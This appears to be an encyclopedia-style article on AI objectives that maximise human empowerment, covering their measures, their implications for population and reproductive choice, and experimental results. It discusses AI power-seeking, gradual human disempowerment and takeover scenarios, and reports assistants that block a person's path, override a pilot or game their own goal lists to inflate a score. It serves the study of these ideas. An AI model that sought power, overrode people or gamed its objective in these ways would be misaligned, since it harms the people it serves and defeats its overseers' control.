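# AI objectives that maximise human empowerment, and their side effects on population and autonomy

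## Why people have proposed that AI should widen human options

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, human empowerment is the proposal that an AI system should act to expand what people can bring about, rather than pursue a goal of its own. The system estimates how many different futures a person could reach from their current situation and picks actions that increase that number. Its designers do not tell it what the person wants, and it does not try to guess. The idea began in robotics and artificial life. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from harming people, have since adopted it.

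Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, simulated a robot and a human in a small grid with a locked door that the human could not open. The human wanted to reach a particular cell beyond the door, but the robot had no information about this goal. Its objective treated every open cell as a possible goal for the human, and its score rose as more of those cells came within the human's reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A robot rewarded for opening doors would have had no reason to move aside, but this one lost score while it blocked the passage. Five runs in one tiny grid are only a proof of concept, as Heitzig and Potham say, and an experiment with one human cannot address how many humans there should be.

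### Why leave the person's goal out

The more familiar approach is for the AI to learn what the person wants. In an assistance game, a much-studied design of this kind, the AI starts out uncertain about a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and learns it through interaction. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that this works only if a true utility function exists and behaviour is enough to identify it. Behaviour often isn't enough. Someone who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, be late, or be on a diet, and an observer cannot tell which. People also change their minds, so even a correct guess goes out of date.

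Another worry is that an AI built to satisfy human intentions will tend to change them, because a person with fewer and more predictable wishes is easier to satisfy. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, and conclude that designers should make preserving people's long-term agency a separate objective from giving people what they currently ask for. Their proposal is similar to the empowerment proposal but more cautious, because an AI could limit losses of agency without trying to maximise anyone's options.

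The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe still needs a list of goals people might have and a model of how they would behave if they had each one, but it doesn't need a belief about which goal is the real one. Their working hypothesis is that a "completely goal-agnostic" system can be useful as well as safe, though they also suggest a middle course in which the AI gradually forms beliefs about actual goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models, describing a method for training coding assistants to increase a programmer's influence over what happens next without inferring the programmer's intention.

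### Agents, horizons and the usefulness of power

The arguments about this objective use a few terms from decision theory. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. A state describes the world at one moment. In the grid, it consists of the positions of the robot, the human and the key, and whether the door is open. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve randomness.

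An assistant that tries to widen another agent's options can obstruct that agent if the assistant's planning horizon (how far ahead it looks) is too short. Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant with a long horizon opened a door for another agent and then got out of the way. With a shorter horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that led to the reward, because the agent would briefly have had few options inside.

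Discounting is a more gradual version of a horizon. The agent multiplies the value of a future outcome by a factor below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 a year, an outcome 20 years away keeps about 82% of its weight, compared with about 12% for a factor of 0.9. Whoever sets the factor therefore decides how much the adult choices of a child born today count relative to the choices of people who are already adults.

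The main argument for widening human options is that power is useful for most goals. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows earlier writers in using "power" to mean roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals.

A simple example shows the mathematics behind the claim. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one outcome and the right path offers a choice of two others. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the agent's favourite is on the right two times out of three. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results like this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). When the right branch has a match for every outcome on the left, plus others, swapping the values of the matched outcomes turns any preferences that favour left into ones that favour right. Preferences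 that favour right are therefore at least as common. In the video game Pac-Man, dying rules out nearly every other outcome, so most reward functions (rules that assign points to states) make it best to stay alive for at least one more step. That example comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which extends the results from perfect optimisers to many other decision procedures.

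Having more power and more options helps with almost any goal. AI safety researchers usually cite this as a warning, because an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to gather power, possibly at humanity's expense. The empowerment proposal applies the same premise to people. If nearly everyone has a use for more options, an assistant can help people by giving them more options, without needing to know their goals.

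Researchers dispute how far the premise holds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. That criticism matters less here, because the case for an assistant that widens human options requires only the weaker claim that extra options usually help the person who has them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a more important problem. He finds some truth in the premise, but also finds that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. Tarsney is writing about what AI agents would seek for themselves, but the same problem arises for an assistant that must quantify a person's power. Even if the assistant's objective is goal-agnostic and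 doesn't depend on that person's actual wishes, its designers must decide which possible goals to count and how heavily to weight them.

### From an agent's own control to everyone's power

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that any organism could use to tell good situations from bad ones. Their original measure had nothing to do with helping anyone. They reasoned that natural selection works through death, which gives a small population too little feedback to learn from. They noticed that a bacterium near sugar, a chimpanzee of high rank and a person with money in the bank all have more things they can do. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

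The three defined empowerment as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can pass into the future state of its world. They counted only the part of the world that the agent's own sensors pick up. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit of empowerment, and an agent with no control has zero. In their experiments, they used the measure to evolve the sensors and actuators of simulated agents.

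Later work applied the measure to helping others. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed it as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules, building on an idea Salge and other colleagues had suggested in 2014. Asimov's robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani point out that even lawyers argue over what "harm" means, and a robot has far less knowledge to rely on. They suggested that a robot instead keep three quantities high. The human's empowerment replaces the First Law, the robot's own empowerment replaces the Third, and the influence of the human's actions on what the robot perceives captures part of the Second. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment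 is highest when the robot blocks the beam, and it drops when the robot crowds the person. Salge and Polani did not present this as a complete ethics for robots, and they treated it as secondary to whatever job the robot has.

Cannell made a much larger claim in an essay addressed to people worried about AI far more capable than humans. He says that safe AI does not need a detailed model of our values and "simply needs to empower us." He reasons that a selfish system would seek knowledge, wealth and influence for itself because these serve almost any long-term aim. An altruistic system could work the same way with someone else's empowerment as its objective, so most technical objections to one also apply to the other. He adds that the human values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change over time, and that locking them into an AI's objective could be disastrous. Reproduction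 is hard to fit into this account, and Cannell grants that creatures driven by empowerment alone would never mate.

These earlier proposals mostly concern one helper and one person, or treat a group as a single agent. Heitzig and Potham wrote their 2025 paper for an AI that affects many people. They replaced empowerment with their own measure, goal-attainment power, which is the logarithm of the effective number of goals a person can reach. It allows for bounded rationality, the fact that people make mistakes and cannot use every option they formally have. Their aggregation rule combines everyone's scores into the one number the AI tries to raise, and is designed to give more weight to people with few options. They also recommended soft maximisation, in which the AI chooses higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest, because any formula for power will leave out something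 that matters.

Their 2026 paper derives much of a revised version from stated axioms. It starts with the chance that a person attains one goal, then builds up to that person's power over all goals, everyone's power at a given moment, and finally power over the long run. Both papers also make a moral argument, which starts from a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. They trace this duty to several traditions in ethics.

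### Gradual disempowerment as a motive

The recent papers also respond to the fear that humanity could lose its influence without a robot uprising or a sudden leap in what AI can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without human participation. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and people have less spending power to steer production. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms or officials who insist on keeping humans involved lose out to those who do not.

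Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence overall even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Heitzig and Potham cite this work in their opening paragraph, and an objective that refers directly to human power seems a natural response to it. It is less clear that such an objective would be enough, because competition would also put pressure on anyone who deployed an empowering AI that earned less than a rival's.

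The forecast has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two scenarios of this kind, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. Someone who rejects the forecast could still want a robot that unlocks doors, but the case for applying the objective to whole populations depends more on the forecast.

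"Disempowerment" covers several losses, and a measure of people's options captures some better than others. Bales separates domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives, and from disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its say over the course of civilisation. A score for what each person can do tracks incapacitation most directly. It could stay high for everyone, with abundant food, travel and entertainment, even if humans lost control of collective decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome of this sort, in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence.

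### The population question

Suppose an AI's objective adds up people's options over many people and many years. If the AI can affect population size, it can change the total by giving existing people more options or by changing how many people exist. This leaves open whether it would favour a larger or smaller population, and whether it would leave the decision to parents. A reproduction mandate is a rule or pressure that removes a person's choice not to have children, and a birth ban removes the choice to have them. Each takes away an option, which seems to count against it under this objective, but gains elsewhere may outweigh one person's loss.

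The designers have said little about this. Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that in very large contexts problems "might arise" with population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, and with deciding who counts as human. In 2026 they wrote that such problems "are likely to arise". Neither paper works through these problems. The formulas are public, so anyone can calculate what they imply when a person enters or leaves the sum, but the result should not be presented as Heitzig and Potham's claim.

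How an empowerment objective affects population and autonomy depends on what the AI measures, how it combines the measurements, and whom it counts. The measure may or may not include the freedom to have a child, or not to have one. The same birth can have different effects on a total, an average and a formula weighted towards the least powerful. The counted population, meaning the people whose options enter the objective, might include only those now alive, or also the unborn, the dead and copied minds.

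## How one person's options are measured

An AI needs a score for one person's options at one moment before it can add up options across a population. The two main candidates are empowerment and goal-attainment power, and only the second is defined in terms of goals. They agree in the simplest cases but differ when outcomes are unreliable or people make mistakes. The designer has to make choices when using either measure, and some of those choices determine how much the freedom to decide whether to have a child adds to the score.

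### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues took their definition of empowerment from information theory, the mathematics of communication. A channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a telephone line, and its capacity is the most information it can carry reliably. Empowerment is the capacity of a channel in which the person's actions are the signal going in and the later state of the world is the signal coming out.

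The definition uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one occurred. Suppose an observer is unsure about the later state S and then learns the person's action A. The average drop in the observer's uncertainty is the mutual information between actions and states:

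mutual information = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty before the observer learns the action, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the highest mutual information the person could produce if they were free to choose their actions with any probabilities p(a):

empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Suppose a person has four buttons, each of which reliably lights a different lamp. If they press each button equally often, the four lamps are equally likely and H(S) is two bits. The button determines the lamp, so H(S | A) is zero. No other pattern of pressing makes H(S) − H(S | A) larger, so the person's empowerment is two bits. If two of the buttons lit the same lamp, only three outcomes would be possible and empowerment would fall to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

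Now suppose that every button lights one of the four lamps at random. H(S) is still two bits, but knowing the button no longer helps to predict the lamp, so H(S | A) is also two bits and the difference is zero. Empowerment is also zero if all four buttons light the same lamp, because there is then no uncertainty to reduce. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relates this to Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness, according to which people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none. A dead agent also scores zero, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment: An Introduction*, so a dead person and a living person with no control get the same score.

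The maximum in the formula has two effects. First, adding a useless action doesn't lower the score. Suppose one button lights the left lamp, another lights the right lamp, and a third lights either at random. Pressing all three equally often produces only 0.67 bits, but the best pattern never uses the third button and produces one bit. Second, empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who always presses the first of the four lamp buttons keeps their two bits. Similarly, a person who never wants children still has whatever empowerment comes from being able to have them.

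### How far ahead to look, and at what

Most useful options take more than one action, so researchers usually treat a whole sequence of actions as one input and look at the state at the end. The length of the sequence, called the horizon, makes a large difference. Salge et al. note that with a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a small room can score as highly as one in an open field, provided the walls are at least a step away.

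Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over five steps for every position in a maze of 100 squares. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to about 11 reachable squares in the worst positions and 46 in the best. If the agent has enough steps to get from any square to any other, every position scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the score gives no reason to prefer one position over another. Salge and colleagues call this problem, where an agent can do everything from everywhere, the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

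The designer must also decide which differences between states count. In another simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent could push a box around a grid. When its sensors registered the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, where it could choose between more combinations of its own position and the box's. When they did not, its empowerment was the same everywhere, even though it could still push the box.

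Later work often uses the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor readings. One reason, given by Cannell, is that an agent scored on its sensor readings could get a high score from a mirror, because everything it does changes what it sees. Designers can still restrict which parts of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version of the formula in which a "sensor" selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If designers tracked only a person's location and possessions, the ability to have a child would therefore count only through its effects on those two things.

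### Why researchers use substitutes

With five possible actions at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion sequences of 20. If the world is partly random, each sequence can end in many states, and measuring empowerment requires finding the best probabilities for all the sequences together.

The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts by giving every action the same probability. It then works out how much the results of each action differ from the average result, raises the probability of the actions with the most distinctive results, and repeats until the answer stops changing. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot that has to act in real time, because every round requires fresh estimates of each action's results.

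One substitute is to count the states a person can reach and take the logarithm. This is exact in a world without randomness, such as the maze, but can be badly wrong in a random one. For example, if a person has four buttons and each lights one of four lamps at random, they can reach four states, so this method gives two bits. The true value is zero, because their choice of button has no effect on which lamp lights.

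Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted a measure fast enough for an assistant working with real users. Their substitute for empowerment, as Heitzig and Potham describe it, uses the variance of the final states a person would reach by acting at random, which the assistant estimates by simulating many random sequences of actions. A wider spread of final states does not always mean more choice, however. Someone who can only move a slider to 0 or 100 has one bit of empowerment, and random choices between those two positions have a variance of 2,500. Someone who can move it to any whole number from 0 to 100 has 6.66 bits, but the variance is only 850. Du and colleagues present their measure as a proxy that keeps the intuition behind empowerment, but as in this example, it can rank two situations in the opposite order from empowerment itself.

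Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate mutual information with contrastive learning. They train a neural network on examples that combine a situation, an action and a later state. In some examples the state really followed the action, and in others it comes from elsewhere in the data. The network learns to tell the two apart, and in doing so forms numerical representations of how strongly actions and later states go together.

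Myers and colleagues define "effective empowerment" as the mutual information between the human's actions and future states while the human works with the robot. It therefore depends on how the person behaves, whereas channel capacity depends only on how they could behave. A person who always does the same thing in a given situation would score zero in that situation, however many alternatives they had. This is a substantial change for questions about autonomy, because an option that someone reliably declines would no longer count.

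### Control over things nobody wants

Even when empowerment is calculated exactly, maximising it can favour control over things that don't matter to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a small example in which a robot decides which of two control panels will respond to a person. One panel has seven switches that don't affect anything the person might want. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives eight choices per step, 512 possible histories and an empowerment of nine bits. The other panel lets the person reach any one of four goals with certainty. They can do this at any of the three steps, or not at all, which gives 13 possible histories and an empowerment of about 3.7 bits.

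A robot that maximised empowerment would activate the useless switches, and the person could then reach none of their goals. Adding more switches or more steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the real world is closer to the example than it may seem, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. They disclose that Claude, a language model, did the derivations in their paper under one author's direction, but anyone can check the one for this example by hand.

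A related problem is that channel capacity depends only on whether different actions have different results. If someone shuffles the wiring of the four lamp buttons, the person still has two bits of empowerment, even if they keep following the old labels and get the wrong lamp every time. In a more extreme case raised by Cannell, certain sequences of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple calculation of channel capacity counts that wealth as already within reach, even though nobody could work out which keys to press.

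### The chance of reaching one goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026) base their measure of a person's options on goals. A goal is a condition the world could satisfy, such as "the lamp is on", and they represent it as the set of states in which that condition holds. The AI's model of how the person would pursue each goal can account for the person's ignorance, habits and mistakes, and for social norms.

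They write C for the person's capability of attaining a given goal from the current state. The calculation follows three rules:

- If the current state already satisfies the goal, C is 1.
- If the process has ended without reaching the goal, C is 0.
- In every other state, C is a discount factor γ times the average value of C in the next state, weighted by how likely each next state is.

Applying these rules repeatedly gives the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is two steps away. If both steps are certain to succeed, C is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the first step works only half the time and failure leads to a dead end, C is half that, or 0.405.

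Six axioms narrow down the form of C. One requires C to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. More than one formula satisfies all six, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest, which they describe as a pragmatic choice. Because C always lies between 0 and 1, no one can dominate the total by caring about a single goal with unlimited intensity.

The probabilities also depend on the AI's own behaviour and on what other people do, which the AI averages over the goals those people might have. Having a child usually takes another person's cooperation, so the value of C for "have a child" would depend on the AI's model of potential partners as well as its model of the person.

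### From one goal to all of them

A person's goal-attainment power, written I, combines the values of C for every goal on the list:

I = log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. If a person can choose between k goals and reach any of them for certain, every C is 1, the sum is k, and I is log₂ k, so the four reliable buttons are again worth two bits. This calculation ignores delays and omits the 2026 paper's requirement that every state satisfy at least one goal on the list. Under that requirement, the person's present state always satisfies a goal, so I cannot fall below zero. Heitzig and Potham drop the requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment, and the examples below do the same.

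They require ζ to be greater than 1, and a comparison from their 2025 paper shows why. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes. Both goals have a C of 1, so the sum is 2 and the person has one bit. A second person can choose which of two coins to toss, and each of the four faces leads to a different outcome. This person can pick the coin that has the outcome they want, but will get that outcome only half the time, so each of the four goals has a C of ½. If ζ were 1, the sum would be 4 × ½ = 2, and the second person would have as much power as the first. If ζ is 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the second person has zero bits.

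With an exponent below 1, the coin tosses would score higher than the certain choice. Channel capacity is one bit in both cases, so it does not reward reliability here.

Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ to 2. If one of k outcomes then occurs at random whatever the person does, the score is −log₂ k, while complete control over the k outcomes scores log₂ k. They find this symmetry natural because the person decides everything in one case and nature does in the other. The argument is partly aesthetic, and other values above 1 also satisfy their axioms.

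As a side effect, the exponent shrinks the weight of distant goals, because it applies to the discount as well as to the probability. With ζ = 2, a goal 20 years away gets about 67% of full weight at a discount factor of 0.99 a year, and 1.5% at a factor of 0.9. The exponent also rewards concentrating a person's chances. If someone has a 60% chance at each of two goals, the squares add up to 0.72. Moving 20 percentage points from one goal to the other makes the chances 80% and 40%, which raises the sum to 0.80.

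Heitzig and Potham deliberately adopt this property as an axiom, which they call reliability preference. For someone with fertility problems, it implies that the score could rise if their slim chance of having a child fell and their chance of reaching an already likely goal rose by the same amount. Heitzig and Potham do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the formula.

### How the two measures compare

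Proposition 3 of the 2026 paper compares I with empowerment, measured as channel capacity, in a simple setting. One person makes a single choice, every possible outcome is a separate goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve their current goal. If ζ is 1 in this setting, I is at least as large as empowerment.

For larger values of ζ, I is at least a modified form of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) × H(S | A), the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In the coin-toss example with ζ = 2, the channel carries one bit and one bit of uncertainty remains about how the coin will land. The modified empowerment is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and I is also zero.

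The table applies both formulas to the examples. In the fifth row, each button lights its intended lamp 90% of the time and otherwise lights one of the other three at random.

| Situation | Empowerment | I with ζ = 1 | I with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable buttons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choice of two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of two coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four buttons with random results | 0 | 0 | −2 |
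| Four buttons that work 90% of the time | 1.37 | 1.85 | 1.70 |
| Four reliable buttons, but the person presses at random half the time | 2 | 1.32 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the relation in Proposition 3 does not hold. The buttons work perfectly, so the channel can still carry two bits. But the person presses the right button on purpose only half the time and by luck in a quarter of the remaining cases, for a total of 62.5%. Channel capacity assumes the best possible use of the actions, whoever is acting, whereas the quantity I uses the AI's model of the actual person, so it falls when that person makes mistakes. This is also why Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to stop adding options once a menu becomes too long for people to handle.

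Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high value of I guarantees at least a certain amount of channel capacity, provided that no single course of events can satisfy two goals at once. However, high channel capacity does not guarantee any particular level of I, as the useless switches show.

They also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. Conditions were favourable, since every outcome was a goal and the simulated person never made mistakes. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises and falls with I averaged 0.58, so the two scores ranked roughly four in five pairs of states in the same order. An AI could behave quite differently depending on which score its designers chose.

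### Every goal counts alike

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from seven axioms. The first, neutrality, requires that I depend only on how many goals have each value of C, not on which goals they are. If a person loses one goal and gains another that is equally attainable, I stays the same. Other axioms then imply that I must be the logarithm of a sum over goals, where each term is a power of C. The logarithm makes power over independent matters add up.

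Because the measure is neutral between goals, the AI doesn't have to judge which ones are worthwhile, but no particular freedom gets special protection. Suppose a person can reach any of 1,000 goals for certain, and one of them is having a child. A birth ban that removed only this goal would lower their score from log₂ 1,000 to log₂ 999, a loss of about 0.0014 bits. A ban that removed only the goal of owning a particular brand of kettle would lower it by the same amount. If parenthood were one of only two goals within reach, the birth ban would lower their score by a full bit. The loss depends on how many other goals the person can reach, regardless of how much parenthood means to them.

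Some rival accounts of freedom take the opposite approach. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed central human capabilities that every society should guarantee, including reproductive choice. Heitzig and Potham mention objections to building an AI around such a list. People struggle to agree on what belongs on it, and the AI would need a deep understanding of what each item means.

### Who decides what counts as one goal

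Specifying the set of possible goals that the AI works from requires some of the judgement that neutrality was supposed to remove. In Appendix E of their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that errors or manipulation in specifying this set can distort the score. One reason they give is that the set may split some goals into many more variations than others.

The birth ban example shows how large the distortion can be. If the designers replace the single goal "have a child" with 1,000 goals that differ in when, where and with whom, and leave the other 999 goals unchanged, the ban removes 1,000 of 1,999 goals. It then lowers the person's measured empowerment by almost exactly one bit, about 700 times as much as before, even though nothing about the person's life has changed. The designers could also split "remain childless" into 1,000 variations, which would make a reproduction mandate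 look more restrictive.

Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list of goals by making every possible state a goal. The AI's model of the world would then determine the goals, and the calculation would be simpler because there would be no list to sum over. But in 2025 they had objected that goals consisting of single states would not behave well when someone made the model more detailed.

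A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a person can choose between several certain outcomes, and a modeller adds a detail that the person cannot control, such as whether a distant coin lands heads or tails. Each outcome splits into two, each with probability ½. With ζ = 2, the person's score falls by one bit, although they have lost nothing they could want. Channel capacity stays the same.

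If an AI can influence its own list of goals or its model, it may be able to raise its score without helping anyone. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" from convenient but inaccurate models and goal sets. Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues write that a robot maximising this kind of objective can game the choice of goals, and they leave the details and a proposed fix to a companion manuscript.

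### Counting options and valuing them

Economists and philosophers were arguing about whether freedom can be counted long before anyone proposed these objectives for AI. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, as opposed to how good the best item is. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them involves a choice.
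- A menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option they share.

Together, these axioms allow only one rule, which is to count the options. For example, a menu of only tea ties with a menu of only juice, so adding coffee to both makes tea and coffee tie with juice and coffee. Coffee alone also ties with milk alone, so adding juice to both makes juice and coffee tie with juice and milk. The menu of tea and coffee therefore ties with the menu of juice and milk, and the same reasoning works for longer menus.

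When every goal is certain, goal-attainment power is the logarithm of the number of goals, so it ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. Neutrality implies Pattanaik and Xu's requirement that any one certain goal is worth as much as any other, and Heitzig and Potham have their own versions of the other two requirements.

Pattanaik and Xu saw a difficulty with their third axiom. Suppose that travelling by train and travelling in a blue car, each as the only option, offer equal freedom. The axiom then implies that they still offer equal freedom when a red car is added to each, but most people would say that the traveller with a train and a red car has more choice than the one with two cars. The rule counts two cars of different colours as two full options, just as a long list of near-identical goals inflates a person's score.

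Amartya Sen, whose capability approach inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure, made a more basic objection in the early 1990s. He argued that nobody can judge how much freedom a menu offers without considering how the person values its options. A choice among three terrible options offers less freedom than a choice among three excellent ones. He also rejected the axiom that all menus with only one option offer the same freedom. Someone who must hop home on one leg is less free than someone who must walk home normally, even though neither has an alternative.

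Sen's objection applies fully to channel capacity, which ignores what people want. Goal-attainment power partly avoids the objection, because its designers can leave out goals that no one would ever want. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu similarly considered counting only the options that a reasonable person might choose. Both remedies require someone to decide what people could reasonably want, and both still give any trivial goal or option they include the same weight as a vital one.

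Heitzig and Potham's middle course would relax this equality. The AI would gradually learn about a person's actual goals and weight each one by how likely the person is to hold it. A parent's wish for another child would then count for more than their ability to buy a different kettle. But the weights would reflect likelihood, not importance, so the AI would discount options it did not expect the person to want. If it became confident that someone wanted children, their freedom to remain childless would add very little to their score, even though they might later change their mind.

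## What option-maximising assistants did in experiments

The earliest experiments tested whether an assistant could help someone without knowing their goal. In small simulated worlds it usually could, if the researchers chose a suitable look-ahead and did not give options too much weight. Researchers have since tested a coding assistant with real programmers and studied what happens to a person whose options the assistant ignores.

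### Heavy blocks and a lunar lander

In *AvE*, Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person behind blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant could shift the blocks but could not see which square the person wanted to reach. Some versions of the assistant increased the person's empowerment, or the faster variance-based substitute for it. Others tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often in 100 trials the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and how many steps the successful trials took on average.

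| What the assistant did | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Raised empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Raised the variance-based substitute | 99%, 8.8 steps | 100%, 6.7 steps |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
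| Inferred the goal with every square as a candidate | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When the list was very long or omitted the right goal, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. The assistant that raised the person's empowerment did not rely on a list of goals, but the person took longer to reach the square.

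The same team recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands. It could not see where the right landing site was, but it earned points for landing there, so the experiment did not test the effect of raising options alone. One version of the copilot also earned a small bonus for the variety of positions the craft could reach. Each person played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

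Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also gave it a higher average score for leaving them in control (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that this copilot steadied the craft but left them with somewhat less sideways control.

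When Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, even though every pilot wanted to land. They attribute this to an excessive priority on stability. The bonus itself may also have favoured hovering, because a craft in the air can still reach more positions than one on the ground.

### The blocked passage

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used simpler scores that an assistant could learn by watching. One was the number of states that the other agent, called the leader, could reach within a set number of steps. The leader learned its own task first, then stopped learning while the assistant trained.

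Researchers tested the assistant in two small grids. In the first, a door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch, and the leader wanted an apple on the far side. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage, so the assistant only had to keep out of the way. The researchers measured the leader's options over 1, 3 or 12 steps, the last of which was enough to cover the whole grid. They set the assistant's discount factor to 0.1 or 0.7, with the higher value giving more weight to the future.

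With a long look-ahead and the higher discount factor, the assistant held the door open in the first grid and stayed well away from the passage in the second. With a short look-ahead and the same discount factor, it stood permanently at the entrance to the passage, and the leader never got the apple. The leader would have had few options inside the passage, and the higher discount factor probably strengthened the assistant's incentive to block it by giving more weight to the low scores of later steps.

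The outcome was the same in all ten runs of each setting. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the blocking as a failure that better settings can prevent, which is true in a grid that an agent can cross in 12 steps. It is much harder to know how far ahead the assistant must look when the benefits of a narrow path may take years to appear.

They also ran the AvE method at every look-ahead from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door at 2 to 5 steps and left the passage clear at 1 and 2 steps, so only the 2-step setting worked in both grids. They suspect that the AvE substitute mixed the assistant's own options with the leader's.

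The results were better in larger games, where the researchers used an even simpler option score, based on how evenly the leader's next move was spread over the possible moves. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. An assistant that raised the leader's option score learned to cooperate about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to shield the leader from pursuers better than assistants that lost points whenever a pursuer caught the leader. This may be because captures are rare, whereas the option score gives an assistant feedback at every moment.

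In another test, the assistant distributed three kinds of resource to two agents, each of which would consume only two of the kinds. When the assistant distributed the resources at random, about 34% of the agents' attempts to consume something failed. When it increased the agents' options, between 7% and 8% failed, about the same as when its training used their actual preferences. The results varied widely around these averages. The test included no third party, and the number of agents stayed fixed.

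### Larger worlds and a locked door

By 2024, the main obstacle was scale. Myers and colleagues report in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that their contrastive method outperformed earlier ones on harder versions of the block-moving grid and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

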